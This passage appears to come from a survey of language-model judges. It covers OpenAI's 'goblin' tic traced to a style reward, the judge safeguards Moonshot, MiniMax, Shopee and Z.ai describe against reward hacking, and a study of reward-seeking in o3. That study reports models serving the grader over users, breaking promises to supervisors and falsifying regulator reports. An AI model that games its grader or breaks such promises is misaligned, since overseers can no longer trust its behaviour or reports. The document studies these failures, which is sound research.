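OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to one of its training rewards. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

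This did not seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that most of them appeared in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

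OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal" and does not say whether a prompted judge, a preference model or something else produced it. The case is good evidence that a fault in a reward for style can affect a released model, but not that a language-model judge was responsible.

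The comparison also doesn't show whether the grader was rewarding the creature words themselves or some other playfulness in the answers with goblins. Deleting only the creature words and scoring the answers again, as in the edit studies, would settle this. The distinction makes little difference for the policy, because the words went with higher rewards in either case.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model then uses the words even more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons,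 trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

A grader's fault can still affect models after the grader is no longer used, if the answers it rewarded end up in the next model's training data. The experiments in the previous two sections could not have found this second route, because they followed each policy through a single run.

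OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex instead. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI's post gives no results from a model trained after these changes. Such results would be the best available test of its explanation, but they could not separate the effect of removing the reward from the effect of filtering the data.

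OpenAI learned of the problem largely because users and employees noticed a memorable word, not because a test score suddenly dropped. A habit such as hedging or flattery might have taken longer to notice.

### Judges that companies have described

Some companies have published more about their judges, though less about the results. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with over a trillion parameters, on the model's own verdicts. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Kimi K2 writes several answers to a prompt and then ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It applies core rubrics on clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone, together with rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Two further rules are there to prevent reward hacking:

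- An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question.
- An answer must not explain why it is a good answer or how well it met the request.

The second rule covers the kind of self-praise that did the most damage in Wang and colleagues' runs, and that Liu, Yu and colleagues found in a policy trained with a reasoning judge. Moonshot gives no figures on how well either rule works. It warns that the model may sometimes sound more certain than it should, because the rules also penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and the core rubrics favour a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation.

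Training a model on its own verdicts can go badly wrong, as it did in Tan, Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs. Moonshot first used preference data to train Kimi K2 as a judge, then kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning with the policy's answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. These updates add outside information about which answers are right, but only for tasks of that kind, so they may do little to correct a judge that overrates confident advice. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a fixed judge.

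Two other design details influence which of the judge's faults affect the policy. Moonshot lets the judge weigh most of the rubrics against its "internal priors", so the written criteria only partly determine the verdict. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, which is one way a small bonus can be enlarged. But ranking can have much the same effect, because a slight preference can put one of two equally good answers ahead.

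Moonshot also describes two narrower safeguards. When a language model checks whether an answer followed complex instructions, a separate check flags answers that falsely claim to have followed them. Another judge, trained to find factual claims that the context doesn't support, provides a reward for faithfulness. Pham and colleagues found that a policy can raise that kind of reward by copying its sources.

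*MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives the clearest account of a judge's bias causing problems in a large training run, which took three weeks on 512 GPUs. The judge preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. MiniMax, the model's developer, first tried to correct this before training the policy by giving the judge training examples of more varied length and quality, adding examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changing its architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning.

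MiniMax therefore monitored length during training. If the policy's answers grew longer without solving more tasks or reasoning in more depth, the team immediately recalibrated the judge. It also limited the influence of extreme rewards. MiniMax doesn't report how often it recalibrated or how much longer the answers became. Still, its account is consistent with the smaller experiments in which a judge's performance on fixed answers was a poor guide to what happened in training. A drawback of recalibration is that rewards from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable.

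The online retailer Shopee took the opposite approach with CompassMax-V3-Thinking. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the company trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before training the policy. Where a reference answer was available, the policy's answer scored 1 if the judge rated it at least as good as the reference and 0 if not. Freezing the judge holds its standard constant during training, but any fault the policy learns to exploit also goes uncorrected.

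*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining three kinds of reward: fixed rules, reward models that return a score, and language models that write an evaluation. Z.ai believes the reward models give steadier scores than the language models but are easier to exploit. If so, the language models' noise is the less serious fault, because it averages out. However, Z.ai presents no experiment to support the claim, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning judges seemed hard to exploit until a reading of the answers they rewarded showed that they were being exploited.

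Z.ai also uses answers by human experts as examples of good style, because it found that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic writing. But in the last stage of training, GLM-5 still learns to imitate checkpoints from earlier stages, including the stage that used these rewards. Some of Kimi K2's fine-tuning examples came from an older model, K1.5, after language models or people had filtered them. In both cases, habits could pass from one model to the next, as the goblins did, although neither company reports an example.

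### Versions of o3 that side with the grader

Most of these safeguards target a particular feature, such as length or praise. A policy might instead learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one of their examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

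Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that serves the grader behaves like one that serves the developer. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of the people the model was meant to serve. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, about an imaginary world in which, for example, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

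If $f$ is one of the two styles, the measure is

$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. The first term is for the copy trained on documents in which the grader prefers $f$, and the second is for the other copy. If they use $f$ in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. (For averages across styles, the researchers use log-odds instead of percentages.) They needed two parties with opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

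The team tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. It fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, covering three pairs of coding styles, every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law), and both ways of matching the styles to the parties. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

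In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
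|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before this fine-tuning, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise, even though the documents said that the company's leaders preferred completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

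To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 points for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

The evidence on how reward-seeking develops comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also described the grader as an automated code grader, and no one has yet shown that training with a language-model judge has the same effect.

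Højmark and colleagues also cite related findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor that read the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. This figure doesn't measure reward-seeking, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training, which is some evidence that the representation affects behaviour.

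Reward-seeking would make a judge's faults harder to predict. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure relies on patterns that a policy already produces, but a policy that can infer what its judge rewards might produce a pattern it had almost never used before. A more accurate judge would leave fewer faults to exploit but might not prevent reward-seeking, because reward-seeking also earns a high reward from an accurate judge.

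Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some cases. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap repeatedly during training, since a sudden rise could be an early warning that the grader has begun to reward something the developer doesn't want. They have not yet tested whether the warning would come in time.
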